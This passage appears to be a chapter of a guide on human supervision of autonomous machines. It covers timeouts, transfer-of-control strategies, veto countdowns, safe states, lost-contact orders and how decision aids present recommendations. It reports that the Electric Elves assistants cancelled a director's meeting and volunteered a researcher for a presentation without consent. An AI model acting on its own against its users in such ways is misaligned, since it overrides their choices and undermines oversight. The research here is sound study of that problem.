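| Buy time | The deadline moves, at a cost to others | Whoever decided how often the machine may do this |
| Enter a safe state | The machine stops work and waits | Whoever judged that state safe in that place |

A machine that gets no answer from the supervisor can end up taking the same action under a veto or a timeout. Under a veto, it announces a plan and acts unless the supervisor objects, so it should be fit to decide alone. Under a timeout, it first refers the decision to the supervisor, usually because a person would choose better, and then makes that decision itself when no answer comes.

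Once the deputy accepts a question, it should disappear from the supervisor's screen, so that the drone gets only one answer.

### One-off handovers in the Electric Elves

A research group at the University of Southern California learned in 2000 how badly a single fixed arrangement can work. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes the group's office system, Electric Elves, which gave each researcher a software assistant called Friday that could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a presentation. According to *Electric Elves* (2008), a retrospective, the project set out to study coordination among programs, and the question of how much the assistants should decide alone came up unexpectedly.

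The difficult decision Friday faced most often was whether its user would reach a meeting on time. The user could usually judge this better than Friday, but might not see the question while colleagues waited in the meeting room.

In the first version, Friday learned from examples which decisions to leave to its user, and then waited indefinitely for an answer. Colleagues wasted their time waiting for people who never replied. The researchers therefore added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted alone. This helped, but when the system ran around the clock it still failed badly:

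- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- Another postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give, again after a timeout.

The timeout kept one person's failure to answer from delaying everyone else. But Friday had little more information after five minutes than at the start, and the time limit was the same whether a mistake would be trivial or serious.

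### Transfer-of-control strategies

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handover with a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a sequence of steps planned in advance. Some steps give the decision to a person or a software agent, often for a limited time. Others change the team's arrangements so that delay does less harm, for example by postponing a meeting. In their notation, H(5)A means the human has five minutes to decide before the decision passes to the agent. HDHA means asking the human, changing the arrangements to allow more time, asking the human again and then letting the agent decide.

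They calculate the expected value of a strategy from the quality of each party's decisions, the chance of an answer by any given time, the cost of delay to the team, and the cost and benefit of buying time. Three results are useful to anyone designing such a sequence:

- The machine should eventually take the decision back if, at some point, the expected cost of further waiting is greater than the advantage of the person's judgement.
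- Buying time helps most when the chance of an answer is moderate. A person who is about to answer doesn't need the extra time, and a person who can't be reached won't use it.
- No strategy is best everywhere. In randomly generated cases, the best one transferred control more than once 70% of the time. When delay was very cheap, it was usually best to give the decision to the best judge and wait. When delay was expensive, it was usually best to ask briefly and then act.

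Electric Elves users took about five minutes on average to answer at their desks, but an hour on a handheld device. In the model, for a small meeting with the user in the office, asking and then acting was worth about 42, acting at once 15, and waiting indefinitely −277. For a large meeting where the user had only a passive role and was away from the department, asking first was worth no more than acting at once, so no single time limit could have suited both cases.

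The new version of Friday changed its strategy as the user moved around, and its settings effectively ruled out a fourth postponement of the same meeting. Users could also forbid particular actions, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime. Over seven months the assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings and never repeated the four failures. They still made mistakes, mostly by asking a few minutes too early.

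The evidence comes from one research group testing its own software, and it compares an earlier period with a later one. As a side effect, some users began arriving a minute or two early so that Friday would not treat them as late and postpone the meeting. A flood supervisor might similarly rush her answers to beat a countdown.

The full planning method is sometimes unnecessary. Three lines of code closed the bidding for a presenter at nearly the same time as the planner did, in a task where circumstances hardly changed from week to week.

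Scerri and other colleagues later extended the idea to simulated teams of uncrewed aircraft. The software treated making a decision as a task that it could assign to a suitable person or program. The harm from a delay is harder to estimate for aircraft than for a meeting, because aircraft burn fuel and keep moving while they wait.

In the flood, drone 5 could have followed this strategy before leaving the school:

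1. Ask the supervisor, and wait ten seconds.
2. Ask the deputy, and wait another ten.
3. Stay for one more minute, and tell the planning software that the empty sector will have to wait.
4. If nobody has answered, leave only if no searcher nearby is overdue.

With this sequence, the drone would still have been at the school at 14:22, even if nobody had answered.

### How long to keep waiting

Each step of a strategy needs a time limit. Suppose a machine has asked a question and waited *t* seconds. Let *λ* be the chance per second of an answer, and *G* the gain from a human decision compared with the machine's own. Let *W(t)* be the total loss from waiting so far, and *W′(t)* the loss from waiting one more second.

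If the machine waits a short extra time Δt, an answer arrives with probability λΔt, which makes the average gain λGΔt. The extra wait costs W′(t)Δt. Dividing both by Δt gives the rule. Keep waiting while

λ × G > W′(t)

Suppose the supervisor's response times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 seconds. The chance of an answer is then 1/20 = 0.05 per second, however long the machine has already waited. If a human decision gains 40 units, each second of waiting gains 0.05 × 40 = 2 units on average. If waiting t seconds loses 0.05t² units in total, the loss grows by 0.1t units per second. The gain and loss per second are equal when 0.1t = 2, so the best time limit is 20 seconds.

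The average benefit of any limit *T*, compared with acting at once, is

V(T) = G(1 − e^(−λT)) − ∫₀ᵀ e^(−λt) W′(t) dt

The first term is the gain multiplied by the chance that the supervisor answers before the limit. The integral adds up the loss from each second of waiting, weighted by the chance that the machine is still waiting. The table also includes an overloaded supervisor, who takes 60 seconds on average to answer.

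| Limit | Benefit if answers average 20 s | Benefit if answers average 60 s |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0 | 0 |
| 6.7 seconds | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| 10 seconds | 12.1 | 1.7 |
| 20 seconds | 14.7 | −4.7 |
| 40 seconds | 10.8 | −32.5 |
| No limit | 0 | −320 |

With no time limit, the supervisor always decides, but on average the delay does as much harm as her judgement does good. When she is overloaded, the best limit falls to 6.7 seconds, and keeping the old limit of 20 seconds is worse than not asking her at all. If delay is as harmful as before, the machine should wait less when she is busy rather than give her longer to answer.

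Even the best time limit helps little when the supervisor is overloaded, because only about one answer in ten would arrive within 6.7 seconds and the question would still interrupt her. Asking a deputy who is free would be better. If he answers in 20 seconds on average and his decisions gain only 30 units, the best limit is 15 seconds and the benefit is 8.9 units.

The result depends heavily on how the harm from waiting grows. If each second of delay adds the same harm and the chance of an answer in the next second stays constant, the comparison between waiting and acting never changes. The machine should then either not ask or wait indefinitely, which agrees with Scerri and colleagues' analysis.

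### Where the waiting rule can fail

The example assumes that an answer is as likely in the first second as in any other, but nobody can read and answer a question in one second. A machine that applied the rule second by second might so stop waiting before the supervisor had finished reading. It is safer to compare whole time limits, as in the table, using response times recorded in rehearsals.

An answer can also become less likely the longer the supervisor stays silent. Suppose she spends half her time on the radio, and takes 60 seconds on average to answer when she is on it and 10 seconds when she is free. After 20 seconds without an answer, the probability that she is on the radio has risen from 50% to 84%. The software can often detect that her radio channel is open, and should use that fact from the start.

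The rule also requires the gain and the loss to be in the same units. This works for minutes of search work but not for danger to people, so the team should again keep danger out of the calculation. An expired timer should never allow Truck 2 to enter a lane where people are walking. If waiting itself endangers someone, the machine should take a step it can undo. For example, a drone can fly to a searcher who has gone silent, and fly back if it isn't needed.

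Scerri and colleagues also assumed that users' replies were correct, which is plausible when people answer questions about their own plans but less plausible for the flood supervisor.

Finally, the rule treats each request as if no others were waiting. In an event like the San Francisco power failure, requests queue behind one another. If the river rises and all 11 flood machines keep their ordinary time limits, several will time out and act alone within the same few seconds. The software should therefore base each limit on the current queue. When more than three requests are open, machines could decide the harmless ones alone and enter a safe state for the rest.

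### Countdowns that are too short for a real veto

A veto gives the supervisor control only if she can understand the case before the countdown ends. Research on cars that hand control back to a driver shows how long people need. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles, one of which analysed 520 cases and found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. Averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

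Drone 5's 20-second countdown may be less generous than it looks beside these figures. Liang and colleagues define takeover time as ending with the driver's first deliberate steering or braking, and a driver can brake before understanding what is on the road.

In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) measured understanding more directly. They showed 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and marked which were faster or slower than their own. Their placement of the cars stopped improving once clips reached about 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

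A person may therefore react in three seconds, know where things are after about ten, and still be unsure after twenty how they are moving. To judge whether a truck will meet a searcher, the supervisor needs to know how both are moving.

She may need even longer than Lu and colleagues' participants, who were young drivers with nothing else to do and watched each clip from the start. Mutzenich (2022) adds that remote operators are inevitably less aware of the situation than someone in the vehicle. But a veto doesn't always require a complete picture. If the message about drone 5 had read "This leaves no camera near the overdue searcher", she might have needed only a few seconds.

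Suppose the message gives only a pair of sector numbers, and she needs eight seconds to notice it, 12 to understand it and three to decide and press stop. That takes 23 seconds, so she could press stop within the 20 seconds only by guessing. If she didn't press it, her silence would still look like consent in the record.

Better alerts solve only part of the problem. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, alerts reduced takeover time by 64.7%. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies, links urgent situations to faster takeovers and handheld devices to slower ones. But a driver who takes over faster may have reacted sooner without understanding the situation any sooner.

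Average times are also a poor basis for a countdown, because a few people take much longer than the rest. Martens and Zhang point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that averages can hide such people and that collisions are outliers. If the supervisor needs 23 seconds on average to judge a drone's move but 35 in her slowest rehearsals, the countdown should be at least 35 seconds.

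Liang and colleagues suggest predicting how long each driver will need to take over and adding a buffer. In the studies they compare, the recommended time exceeded the takeover time by six seconds on average. They warn that drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm, so a longer countdown isn't always better.

Some actions can start before the countdown ends. Petersen and von Stryk use separate settings for the delay before a robot acts and the time during which a veto still works. Drone 5 could leave after five seconds and still turn back if the supervisor objected a minute later. A late veto would be useless for a missile launch, which nobody can undo. If an action is irreversible and can't wait until the supervisor understands it, the team should treat it as the machine's own decision, and the supervisor should set limits on it beforehand.

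### When stopping is not safe

A machine that has reached a safe state can wait while a person takes time to understand the situation. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a process, drawn from interviews with experts, in which the car notifies a remote operator while it carries out a manoeuvre to minimise risk. The operator takes over once the car has reached a safe state, and so doesn't have to take charge of a moving car at a few seconds' notice.

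But a state that is safe for the car may be dangerous for others. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car stopped in the middle of a street in Austin and blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. The Austin Chronicle reported that the ambulance took another route and that city officials said the blockage had not affected patient care. Minutes later, four or five more Waymo cars stood at a nearby junction with ambulances backing up behind them. Firefighters and police tried for several minutes to direct the cars with hand signals, but the cars moved only after responders had contacted remote assistance. A police officer got into the first car and drove it out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

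In Dallas that May, a deputy constable found an empty Waymo car sideways across a street near an apartment explosion. KERA News' *Oak Cliff apartment explosion first responder was blocked by a Waymo* (2026) describes the body camera video. The car connected him to a remote assistant, who took more than 30 seconds to tell him that the system seemed to have a problem. When he offered to move the car himself, the assistant first asked for his agency and badge number. The exchange took about three and a half minutes. The assistant eventually unlocked the car so he could drive it away, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*. Waymo replied that the car had been giving way to traffic during a three-point turn, and that other vehicles had passed unimpeded.

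Even if Waymo is right about the traffic, the officer could see what was needed but had to wait for someone who couldn't. People beside a stopped machine need a quick way to move it. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules the state has adopted that deal with part of this problem. Companies must answer emergency responders within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override. Officials can close an area electronically, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it. The emergency provisions have been in force since 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. In Dallas, though, part of the delay came after the assistant had answered, so a time limit for answering calls would not have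 prevented that part.

The flood team needs a different safe state for each machine, and a next step for when that state stops being safe.

| Machine | Safe state | What makes it unsafe | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Hovering | A falling battery or rising wind | Fly home, or land on a roof chosen beforehand |
| Truck | Parked with its brakes on | Rising water, or an ambulance that needs the lane | Back out to the last wide, dry place; let any rescuer on the spot move it |
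| Ground robot | Standing still | Water in the cellar, or people who need the stairs | Return to the last dry landing and keep to one side |

A hovering drone can wait only as long as its battery allows. If it has 14 minutes of battery left, needs five to fly home and must keep three in reserve, it can hover for six. It should show the supervisor that limit with its question, because after six minutes it must fly home even if no one has answered.

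### Lost contact and orders prepared in advance

When the link fails, the question may never have reached the supervisor, so a missing answer doesn't mean they ignored it. The chance of an answer in any given second then depends on how soon the link is likely to return. If it is unlikely to return soon, under the waiting rule the machine should act almost at once.

A machine often can't tell a lost message from a slow answer. Scerri and colleagues make this point about email, where the sender may not know whether anyone has read the message. The flood software should therefore return one receipt when a question reaches the command vehicle and another when somebody opens it. If no receipt arrives, the machine should follow its orders for lost contact. If the question has arrived but nobody has opened it, the question should go to the deputy. If somebody has opened it, the machine can wait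 until its time limit, because that person is probably working on an answer.

When an event leaves machines needing the supervisor's answer, it may also cut their connection. The San Francisco power failure knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The team should therefore plan for several machines to lose contact at once.

Drone 4's order was to hover for 30 seconds and then fly back to the start. A better order would cover these points:

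1. *When it applies.* The drone has had no link for 30 seconds.
2. *What to do.* Fly home, unless an overdue searcher is in view. In that case, stay with him until the battery reaches the level needed for the flight home plus the reserve.
3. *Where to go.* Use the agreed route and height, so that several drones flying home at once don't collide. If the landing place is under water, use the second one on the list.
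4. *What never to do.* Don't fly below the height of the power lines to look for a signal.
5. *When it expires.* The supervisor reviews the order every hour, because a launch site that was dry in the morning may be flooded by the afternoon.
6. *What to do when contact returns.* Report position, battery level and anything found, and then wait for new orders.

A message delayed by a lost link can be dangerous when it arrives. Suppose the supervisor approved truck 2's route at 14:21, when the lane was clear, but the approval reached the truck at 14:26, after two searchers had walked into the lane. Each approval should carry an expiry time, and the truck should request a new approval if the old one has expired or the lane is no longer clear.

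Everybody in the command vehicle should have a copy of these orders so they can work out where a silent drone is likely to be. The person who approved an order answers for what it makes the machine do.

Searchers also need orders for lost contact, but theirs should leave room for judgement. A searcher whose radio fails could have orders to go to an agreed footbridge within 20 minutes, unless he is helping someone he can't leave. The deputy would then send one person to the footbridge and another to his last reported position.

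## Presenting recommendations that can be checked in seconds

A supervisor who answers in time can still approve a bad plan, because she may have only a few seconds to judge an aid's recommendation. How the aid presents it partly determines whether she can find a mistake in that time.

### One recommendation in two forms

Suppose it is 14:22 in the flood. The searcher at the school is still silent, no camera is near him, and the planning software recommends sending drone 5 back. It could show the supervisor this message beside a live picture of a roof:

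> Send drone 5 to the school. It arrives at 14:24. Drone 2 is a minute closer but is watching a family on the mill roof. The east bank will have no camera until 14:31.

At four words a second, she can read this in under nine seconds. The choice depends mainly on whether the family is still on the roof, which she can check by glancing at the picture. If a truck has already picked them up, she sends drone 2 instead.

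The software could also show her this:

> Recommended reallocation: D5 to sector 14. Mission utility 0.87 (+0.06). Confidence 91%. Main factors: coverage 0.41, battery 0.22, wind 0.19, priority 0.18. Three alternatives available. Approve?

This message is shorter, but she couldn't check it even in ten minutes. She would have to look up the sector number and guess what the 91% refers to. The factors show what went into the score, but she couldn't tell from them whether any of it was wrong. The message also leaves out the family on the roof.

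The difference comes from a few choices that the designer has to make for every kind of recommendation.

A single recommended option is quick to read, but the supervisor has to work out the alternatives herself. Showing the second-best option too, with the reason it ranked lower, lets her compare the two. A third or fourth option mostly adds reading time.

Someone in a hurry tends to look for support for the answer she already has, so the message should include the best reason to reject its advice. Here, the reason is that the east bank loses its camera for nine minutes.

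Stating the source of uncertainty, such as "The photograph of the lane is an hour old", shows the supervisor where the recommendation might be wrong and what to look at, whereas "91% sure" gives her nothing to check.

*Predicted consequences.* The message should give the predicted losses as well as the gains. The 14:20 notice of drone 5's move did not mention that the school would lose its only camera.

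The aid can show its recommendation at once or hold it back until the supervisor has made her own choice. Several experiments have measured how much longer the second approach takes.

### Three levels of transparency

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory, led by Jessie Chen, developed the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, which sorts the information an operator needs into three levels. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017) describes the model and the experiments that tested it.

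| Level | What the operator can understand | In the flood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the aid is doing or plans to do | Drone 5 is going to the school |
| 2 | Why | A searcher there is overdue, and drone 2 is watching a family |
| 3 | What the aid expects to happen | Drone 5 arrives at 14:24, and the east bank has no camera until 14:31 |

In the experiments, each level adds to the ones before it, and level 3 displays often also include the aid's uncertainty. The model is a useful checklist of what to tell an operator, but following it doesn't guarantee that the operator can use the information. The unusable message above also has a plan, some reasons and a predicted result.

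### Experiments on supervising several vehicles

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) had people direct a mixed group of simulated uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, an aid recommended plan A as its first choice and plan B as its second. Participants did eight missions at each level of transparency. In three of each eight, plan A was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence.

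According to Barnes and colleagues, performance improved as the level rose. People at the two higher levels accepted more of the correct recommendations and rejected more of the wrong ones, with no increase in workload or response time. They also trusted the aid more at the highest level, but only that level's display included uncertainty, so the experiment couldn't separate the effect of the predictions from that of the uncertainty.

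A follow-up by Stowers and colleagues did separate them. Adding uncertainty improved performance, most clearly in rejecting wrong recommendations, but it did not significantly raise trust. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), a related evaluation, operators performed better when the interface showed uncertainty, even though the interface seemed less usable.

The benefit of showing uncertainty may depend on the task. Barnes and colleagues report that, with a small robot that accompanies an infantry squad, explaining the robot's reasoning raised trust, but showing uncertainty as well brought no further advantage. In *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) also found that showing uncertainty did not raise trust further, and they concluded that greater transparency need not increase workload.

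### A replication with a less comfortable result

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports a larger experiment with 131 students. Each student did 200 missions. In each mission, they had at most 25 seconds to choose between two vehicles, weighing travel time, fuel use and how easily others would spot the vehicle. An aid recommended one of the two and was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, the display showed only how the aid ranked the three criteria. In the other half, the display also showed how the aid had calculated each vehicle's score and what the aid predicted would happen.

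With the fuller display, students accepted more of the correct recommendations, decided faster and reported less workload, but they did not reject more of the wrong ones. Overall, they were better at telling good advice from bad, but also more inclined to agree with whatever the aid recommended.

Other experiments with uncrewed vehicles have had mixed results on how far transparency protects people from bad advice. Tatasciore and colleagues cite one by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in which more transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice and worse overall at telling right advice from wrong. In another, by Gegoff and colleagues (2023), transparency helped people reject wrong advice when they knew the aid was unreliable, but not when they knew it was highly reliable, perhaps because they no longer looked closely at the explanation.

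The source of the aid's mistakes may explain part of the disagreement. In Mercado and colleagues' missions, the aid was wrong because of outside information, and a person who understood its reasoning could see that the new information didn't fit. In Tatasciore and colleagues' missions, the aid failed to account for something on the map, such as rain on a vehicle's route, or miscalculated its effect. When it failed to account for rain, the rain symbol was missing from the graph that explained its choice. Students had to compare the graph with the map to notice the omission, which is hard to do in 25 seconds. An explanation built from the same data and calculations as the recommendation will usually repeat its mistakes.

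For the same reason, the flood message should show the live picture of the roof, not just report that a family is there. It should also be short. Barnes and colleagues describe experiments in which an aid suggested new routes for a convoy. Brief text explanations made operators less likely to accept bad suggestions, but unnecessary information hurt their performance.

### When a confidence label helps

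About half of the students in Tatasciore and colleagues' study also saw, on every mission, whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They knew these labels meant 90% and 60%. Overall, the labels did not improve accuracy, speed or workload.

The students did use them. When the aid was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of its recommendations, both wrong and right, without getting better at telling them apart. They also took longer and reported a higher workload.

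The labels could make little difference because both meant the recommendation was more than 50% likely to be right. Someone who must choose between two plans with no other evidence should accept any such recommendation, so neither label would change that person's choice. On the "somewhat confident" missions, a student who rejected every recommendation would be right 40% of the time, compared with 60% for one who accepted them all.

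Labels can help more when they separate good advice from bad more sharply. In a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots used an aid for dealing with ice on an aircraft. The aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and 25% of the time when it was low. Pilots who saw its current confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice than those who knew only its overall reliability. Some who saw the current confidence rejected all low-confidence advice, which was a good rule on average but made them reject the quarter of that advice that was right.

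The flood team should therefore attach a different action to each label. For example, when confidence is below a certain level, the software could request a new photograph instead of recommending a lane for the truck.

### Advice before or after the supervisor's own answer

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked people recruited online to choose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to the aliens' symptoms. Participants earned one point for the best medicine, half a point for a correct but inferior one and nothing for a wrong one. An AI aid recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%, each with a short explanation.

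In the main experiment, 316 people each worked on puzzles for 20 minutes. Some had no visible timer. Others saw a clock for the whole session and a 60-second countdown for each puzzle. The countdown turned red at zero, but they could still answer. One group got no advice, a second got it with the puzzle, and a third got it after giving an initial answer, which they could then change. A fourth group got a random mix. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that people followed.

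| | Average score, no timer | Average score, timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer | Seconds per puzzle, timer | Over-reliance, no timer | Over-reliance, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

Without a timer, it made little difference whether people saw the advice before or after answering. With a timer, people who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster per puzzle than those who answered first, but they followed bad advice more often. The two groups scored about the same. In 20 minutes, someone who takes 41 seconds per puzzle finishes 29, while someone who takes 55 seconds finishes 21.

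These figures suggest that showing the advice first is better under time pressure. But half of the bad recommendations were merely inferior and still earned half a point, so following them carried a small penalty. If following bad advice could send a truck towards people on foot, a display that raises over-reliance from 44% to 59% is much harder to defend. The participants were also laypeople doing puzzles with all the information on the screen.

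An earlier experiment with 159 people switched the timer on and off every five minutes. People who had worked with the timer kept working in much the same hurried way after it disappeared. If supervisors do the same, one who learns to skim recommendations in a rushed rehearsal may keep skimming them when there is time to read them.

### Clinicians with a clock running

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 surgeons, doctors and other clinicians whose job is to decide quickly. They came from six US health systems and worked through 12 simulated cases of injured children. In each case, they listened to a spoken report lasting about 90 seconds and had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery.

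In some cases they had no aid. In others, a screen summarised the findings during the report, and in the rest it also showed risk estimates and recommendations afterwards. The researchers made a quarter of the recommendations wrong.

The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendations as with no aid. The summary alone did not significantly improve the clinicians' decisions, but it also wasn't significantly worse than the summary with recommendations. Neither kind of aid slowed them down.

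It isn't clear that the recommendations caused the improvement. In about a third of the decisions with a recommendation, the clinician had finished the case before it appeared. Even the final answers that clinicians picked while the report was still running were 64% accurate in these cases, compared with 56% with no aid. After a correct recommendation appeared, 15 answers changed from wrong to right, but 15 changed to wrong. The result is stronger evidence for having such an aid than for any particular explanation of why it works.

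Two other recent experiments tested whether time pressure makes people more likely to follow bad advice. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images. The AI aid improved their performance overall, but they dropped a correct estimate for wrong advice at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make this significantly more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Van Rossum (2025), in *Under Pressure*, a master's thesis with 74 participants, found a stronger bias towards agreeing with advice under time pressure.

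Whether people see a recommendation before or after making their own decision may matter more than how much time pressure they are under. Mastrianni and colleagues compare two experiments. In one, people saw predictions at the start, and with less time they were less likely to move away from a wrong prediction. In the other, people saw recommendations after making an initial decision, and with less time they were less likely to give up that decision. Because people stuck with whatever came first, a designer who chooses the order is also choosing whether to rely on the aid or on the supervisor's initial judgement when time is short.

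### Why one display helps some people and harms others

Swaroop and colleagues split their participants in half by how often they followed bad advice. The half that followed it less often, when using the aid, outscored both the aid alone and people without it. The other half did not outscore the aid alone.

The two groups also needed different displays. On hard puzzles under time pressure, people who tended to over-rely scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The others scored about the same either way and were faster with the advice first. Using one display for everyone would therefore either slow down half the people for no clear benefit or lead the other half to make avoidable mistakes. This comparison was exploratory and used small groups, so the exact scores are uncertain.

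A person's tendency to over-rely on recommendations was fairly stable, and behaviour in the first half of a session predicted behaviour in the second. Personality questionnaires did not reliably predict over-reliance. A flood team should therefore identify supervisors who over-rely by watching how they handle wrong recommendations in a rehearsal, rather than by judging their temperament.

Clinicians also differed in how they used the recommendations. In Mastrianni and colleagues' study, 18 participants said they had considered them and 12 said they had ignored them. One emergency doctor found it useful to see a recommendation that conflicted with their own view, even if it was wrong, because it made them pause and think. A surgeon found the same experience unsettling and said it led to second-guessing. A surgical resident assumed that the aid had learned from the best standard, and so expected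 to be more afraid of contradicting it in a real emergency.

Rank therefore matters as well as skill. A new deputy who believes they will have to explain overruling the software, but not following it, may accept a recommendation even when the display makes its error easy to see. The team can fix this by asking for a reason equally often after acceptances and rejections.

### Control and responsibility in a triage experiment

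A recommendation leaves the decision to a person, at least formally. van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, compared this arrangement with two that leave the person less to decide. Seven Dutch health professionals sorted simulated patients in a pandemic, sending each one to intensive care, to a ward or home. There were too few beds, and patients got worse while they waited. After a round alone, each participant worked with software in three ways:

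- *Advice.* The software recommended a place for each patient and estimated the chance of survival for each option. The participant decided.
- *Divided work.* The software kept the straightforward patients and passed the moral dilemmas to the participant, who could change the division.
- *Autonomy.* The software decided everything by rules based on the participant's own answers to a questionnaire about values. The participant watched and could not intervene.

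When given advice, all seven participants felt strongly responsible for the patients, rating their responsibility at about 4.6 out of 5 on average. The average fell slightly, to about 4.2, when they divided the work, and they felt least responsible when the software decided alone. They had supplied the values it used, and several agreed that it followed those values, but none felt that this gave them control.

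Similarly, a flood supervisor who writes a policy in the morning answers for what it makes the drones do in the afternoon, but she may not feel responsible, which gives her less reason to watch. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest simulating the effects of such choices when people make them. The planning software could replay the previous day's search under her new policy and show her which searchers would have lost their camera.

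Participants felt in control when they had advice, but many changed their decision when it differed from their own opinion. They thought the advice reflected what doctors generally do, and one said that "all those other doctors probably know best". In fact, the researchers had built it from the choices of ten people with no medical expertise.

The software offered explanations that might have prevented this, but participants rarely read them. One said of the autonomous version, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients". Afterwards, all the participants said the explanations were useful. Asking supervisors in a debriefing whether they value explanations may therefore reveal very little about whether they use them.

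Participants did use the survival estimates, and five of them missed having them when the software divided the work instead. A number they needed for the decision was more useful than a paragraph about how the software had reached its answer. They most often asked for an explanation because the software's answer differed from theirs. The flood software could likewise show its full reasoning only when the supervisor picks a different option from the one it recommends.

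This study was exploratory and based mainly on interviews. Everyone tried the three arrangements in the same order, with the autonomous one last, so fatigue or practice may have affected the answers. One person missed the divided-work round because of a technical fault.

### When the aid is nearly always right

In these experiments the aids were wrong in a quarter or more of cases, so people had regular reminders to check. A good aid in daily use gives few such reminders. Suppose the flood software is wrong once in 200 recommendations and makes 60 in a shift. The chance of a shift without an error is 0.995^60, or 74%. The supervisor could work for a week without seeing a wrong recommendation.

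She would then have good reason to stop checking most of them. A check saves time on average only if

e × k × L > c

Here *e* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *k* is the chance that the check catches the error, *L* is the time lost by accepting a wrong recommendation, and *c* is the time the check takes. Suppose a check takes ten seconds and catches 80% of errors, and a wrong drone move wastes five minutes. If the aid is wrong a quarter of the time, a check saves 0.25 × 0.8 × 300 = 60 seconds on average. If it is wrong one time in 200, a check saves 1.2 seconds on average, far less than the ten it takes.

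This decline in checking is partly a sensible response to a reliable aid, although its usual name, *complacency*, makes it sound like a moral failing. Tatasciore and colleagues point to theories in which people direct their attention according to how much they expect to gain from looking. The habit becomes dangerous when it spreads to decisions where a mistake could kill someone. The Tempe crash shows how serious an operator's inattention can be, although her job was to watch a road, not to check recommendations.

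The supervisor won't check every recommendation, even if the flood team tells her to. The team should instead list the few kinds that always need a check, such as any truck movement near people on foot, and let her accept routine drone moves without one.

Reliable aids can also weaken the supervisor's own ability. If the software chooses every drone, she gets practice approving choices but not making them, which she will have to do when the software fails. The experiments by Swaroop, Tatasciore, van der Waa and their colleagues lasted at most about two hours per person, so they can't show how much skill people lose over months.

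Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment on nutrition choices in which people learned more from explanations without recommendations than from no aid. When people received a recommendation after making their own decision, they learned no more than they did without aid. An aid that presents the evidence without a recommendation may therefore help people keep their skills, but it is slower than a supervisor in a hurry needs.

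### What the remedies cost

The team can plant wrong recommendations among the real ones as practice cases, so that the supervisor sees errors more often than once every few shifts. Six cases at 15 seconds each take a minute and a half. To keep them harmless, the software must block any resulting order and reveal the error as soon as she answers. Planting too many could make her reject good advice, since adding six to 60 real recommendations would make the aid look wrong about 9% of the time.

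Practice doesn't guarantee improvement. In a study by Tatasciore and colleagues, students learned after each of 200 missions whether the aid had been right, yet the fuller display still didn't help them reject wrong advice more often. Practice should therefore also show the supervisor where on the screen she could have seen the error.

The supervisor also needs to practise without the aid, using recordings of earlier searches rather than a real search. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment, people under time pressure scored 0.51 without advice and 0.74 with it, but the advice did not make them faster. Practising without the aid during a real search would therefore mostly lead to worse decisions, not slower ones.

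Asking people to answer before they saw the recommendation added 14 seconds to each decision in Swaroop and colleagues' experiment. For a supervisor who handles 30 recommendations an hour, that would take seven minutes of every hour. This is too much for drone moves, but reasonable for a truck that is standing safely and waiting to enter a lane where people are walking. The screen could show her pictures of the lane and reveal the recommendation only after she taps "go" or "stay". Mastrianni and colleagues note that people tend to find systems that do this less useful, so the team shouldn't drop the rule just because supervisors dislike it.

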